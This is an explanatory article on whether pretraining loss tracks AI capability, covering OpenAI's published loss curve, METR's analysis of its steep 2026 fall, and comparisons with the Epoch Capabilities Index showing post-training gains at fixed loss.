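People are much worse judges than an ideal judge. The Direct Approach allows for this, and its estimate of the computation needed depends heavily on the size of the allowance. Suppose a scientific paper has 5,000 tokens and a human reader needs 50 times as much text as an ideal judge. To fool this reader, the model must come within 0.046 nats of the floor. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, that would take tens of thousands of times as much computation as training Chinchilla did. Fooling an ideal judge would take more than 10¹⁵ times as much as training Chinchilla.

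The answer also depends on the fitted constants. With the corrected constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, fooling the same human reader would take only about 900 times Chinchilla's computation. Neither figure is very reliable, because a fitted floor is not a measurement of the entropy of text.

The premise is also open to objection. The loss law describes loss on a broad mixture of text, and loss on scientific papers may approach its floor at a different rate. A model that imitated papers perfectly would write mostly typical ones, whereas papers that change a field contain something new. The method gives only an upper limit on the computation required, because a model might do valuable research long before it could pass for a human author.

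Epoch AI also built an interactive version. Its default settings gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI, but Epoch AI cautioned that the outputs were not the authors' overall view of when such AI would arrive.

### OpenAI's loss curve

The Direct Approach compares a model's loss with a floor that nobody can observe. A simpler option is to compare it with the losses of earlier models whose abilities are known. Outsiders could not do this for the leading commercial models until November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the data to support a proposal that AI developers use loss as a shared measure in safety standards.

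OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The second column below shows three of the values, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Compressed size of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 179 kilobytes |
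| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 164 kilobytes |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 137 kilobytes |

The last column is the basis of Pachocki's argument. Pachocki thinks that most of the techniques for different AI abilities only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a very large amount of text. On this view, the best way to follow progress in AI is to measure how well the models compress text.

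Compression and prediction are equivalent in a precise sense. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a token to which a model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, and that arithmetic coding can store a long text to within a couple of bits of the total for its tokens. The average number of bits per token is the model's loss, converted from nats to bits. A model that predicts code better therefore compresses it into a smaller file, not counting the size of the model itself.

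The claim that better compression means greater intelligence is empirical, because a model can save bits by learning any regularity, from a program's logic to its variable names. Huang and colleagues' results for 31 public models suggest that compression and intelligence usually go together. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, likewise finds it "fascinating" how well OpenAI's losses still correlate with how good the models seem in use.

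According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. No scaling law gives that threshold. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### A sudden acceleration

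In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plotted the losses of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates. They fitted two straight lines with a break between them, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

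If the training recipe stays fixed and computation grows by the same factor every year, a scaling law predicts that the loss will fall by fewer nats each year, so improvement in the loss would slow rather than accelerate.

For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast with the same exponent and floor, the logarithm of effective computation (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training recipe) has to grow at least 7.1 times as fast. The table shows how much faster effective computation would have to grow, for several possible growth rates before the break.

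| Yearly growth in effective computation before the break | Yearly growth needed afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 18-fold |
| 2-fold | 140-fold |
| 3-fold | 2,400-fold |

The lower rows are implausible because no developer can increase its effective computation a thousandfold every year, but the upper rows are quite plausible for a company that had neglected pretraining and then caught up.

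gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for this explanation. The pseudonymous commenter writes that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have trained larger models in quick succession with computing power it already had. gw considers this the explanation that others have to beat, but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

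Two other facts support it. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a loss similar to that of GPT-4.5 from February 2025, so the first part of the steep fall only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached with an earlier model. Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, also has a less distinct break. Techkoll reports METR's view that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

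Catching up may not be the whole explanation, because a better training recipe can also lower the loss a lot. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the startup Magic reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the computation. By the Chinchilla formula, a gain of that size would cut the loss above the floor by almost half. A chart of losses against release dates can't separate such gains from the effect of more computation, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation.

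### Could the measurement be misleading?

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer, which has a larger vocabulary, needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.86 under the old one. The flat stretch of the curve would then leave out about two years of progress at the rate METR found for that period. The tokenizer change would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

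The amount of held-out code is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Testing all the models on the same text makes comparisons between them more reliable, but a small sample may represent only a few kinds of program.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Vladimir Ivanov describes one of Ord's criticisms in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code may have improved more than their general ability to predict text. Ivanov compared losses on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection for 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The three losses were strongly correlated, although the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI may have changed its training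 text more than the other developers.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

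To show what loss misses, Kaplan compared it with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The underlying statistical model gives each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch AI fits all these numbers at once, so it can compare two models that took different tests, provided that enough other models link the tests together. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

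oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the losses and index scores. The table adds the scores that Epoch AI calculated itself, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score, Kaplan | Index score, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 (124–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 (141–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (145–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 (135–139) |
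| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 (130–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 (140–143) |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so the Claude losses are not comparable with OpenAI's. Within OpenAI's series, GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 nats in loss and by 22 points on Kaplan's index. The 22-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. The intervals are far too narrow for chance to explain it, though the gap between the first two Claude models could be noise.

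GPT-4.5 is evidence that lower loss still helped. It has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, and neither is a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers). But GPT-4.5 came out nine months later, and better post-training may explain some of the difference. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3, a reasoning model, despite having a lower loss.

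Later models follow the same pattern. GPT-5.5 has a similar loss to GPT-4.5 but scores 159 on Epoch AI's index, 21 points higher. The loss changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, but the index rose from 126 to 153.

An even clearer case comes from DeepSeek, which built four models on one base model. The four therefore have exactly the same pretraining loss:

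| Model | Release | Index score, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133 (129–136) |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | January 2025 | 140 (137–141) |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 137 (134–139) |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142 (140–143) |

Post-training added about 9 points here within five months. Differences in pretraining text can't explain the gap, because all four models share the same pretraining run.

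The index is also an average, so it too can hide differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Claude leads by 167 to 164.

### How reinforcement learning opens the gap

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model judges the results, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. Much of the gain comes from teaching the model to work in steps.

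Suppose a base model gets a 20-step calculation right 1% of the time when it answers at once. If it gets each step right 98% of the time when it writes the steps out, and its mistakes are independent, it will reach the right answer in 67% of attempts. A model that learns to write out the steps can therefore improve this much without learning more arithmetic.

Base models are trained on text that includes worked solutions and can produce them, but not reliably, because training on ordinary text does little to encourage this. Reinforcement learning makes it the usual behavior and also rewards checking results and dropping approaches that fail. None of this helps a model predict the next token in someone else's program. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki acknowledges that this way of working, called chain-of-thought reasoning, doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

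According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge. If that is right, the two kinds of training depend on each other. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that succeed at least occasionally, and a better base model succeeds on more problems before reinforcement learning starts.

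The timing of progress fits this account. Epoch AI found that the highest index score rose by about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived in September 2024. In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning within the same few months, so it is hard to separate their effects. One of the four measures showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the gains depend partly on what developers choose to train for.

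In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at each company separately. OpenAI's index scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic adopted it later.

### Falling loss without faster scores

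On 5 December, three METR researchers pointed out that scores had not risen faster when OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, as they should have if loss drives ability. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend at the corresponding time.

The METR researchers suggest that a model's benchmark results depend on how good its base model is and how effectively it uses additional output tokens, for instance to reason. The benchmarks behind both indexes let models write as much as they need. The researchers hypothesize that OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of output tokens until 2025 and more from better base models in 2026, so total progress could stay steady while its sources changed. METR reviewed their research note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

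Comparing the slopes of two such curves is also a problem. Loss is measured in nats and the index in points, and there is no law by which equal falls in loss should produce equal gains in points. The index can't show that lower loss has stopped helping, because nobody knows how fast the index would have risen if OpenAI's loss had stayed flat.

### Measuring how much comes from outside pretraining

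Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when their base loss stays the same. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on text newer than its training data, adjusted it for the tokenizer, and fitted a formula of this form:

index score = a − b × loss + c × release date

The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). With release dates in years, c was 6.9 (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so if two models have equally good base models, the one released a year later should score about 6.9 points higher.

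The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in the base loss. The rest was associated with lower loss. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or miscellaneous text instead of code.

This is a much closer relation than Patel and colleagues found between reasoning models' loss on web pages and their scores on difficult benchmarks. Several differences between the studies favor Ivanov's formula. It predicts an index that averages many benchmarks, it includes the release date, and it covers models of very different sizes, which makes any link with loss easier to see. Ivanov also did not test the formula on models left out of the fit.

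The release date stands for everything besides base loss that improved with time, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and perhaps training on material that resembles the benchmarks. The 6.9 points therefore don't measure the contribution of reinforcement learning alone. With only 19 models, the result is also sensitive to which ones are in the sample. It shifted more when Ivanov looked at a single company's models, though 52% stayed within the margin of error.

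The sample also leaves out non-reasoning models, so it misses the biggest jump. GPT-4o and o3 came out 11 months apart with almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher, about three times the gain that Ivanov's rate implies for that period. Ivanov cautions that the rate may not hold for the leading closed models. The rate also depends on how developers divided their effort in 2025 and 2026. If they could no longer improve their base models, they would have more computation and staff for post-training, and scores at a fixed loss might rise faster than before.
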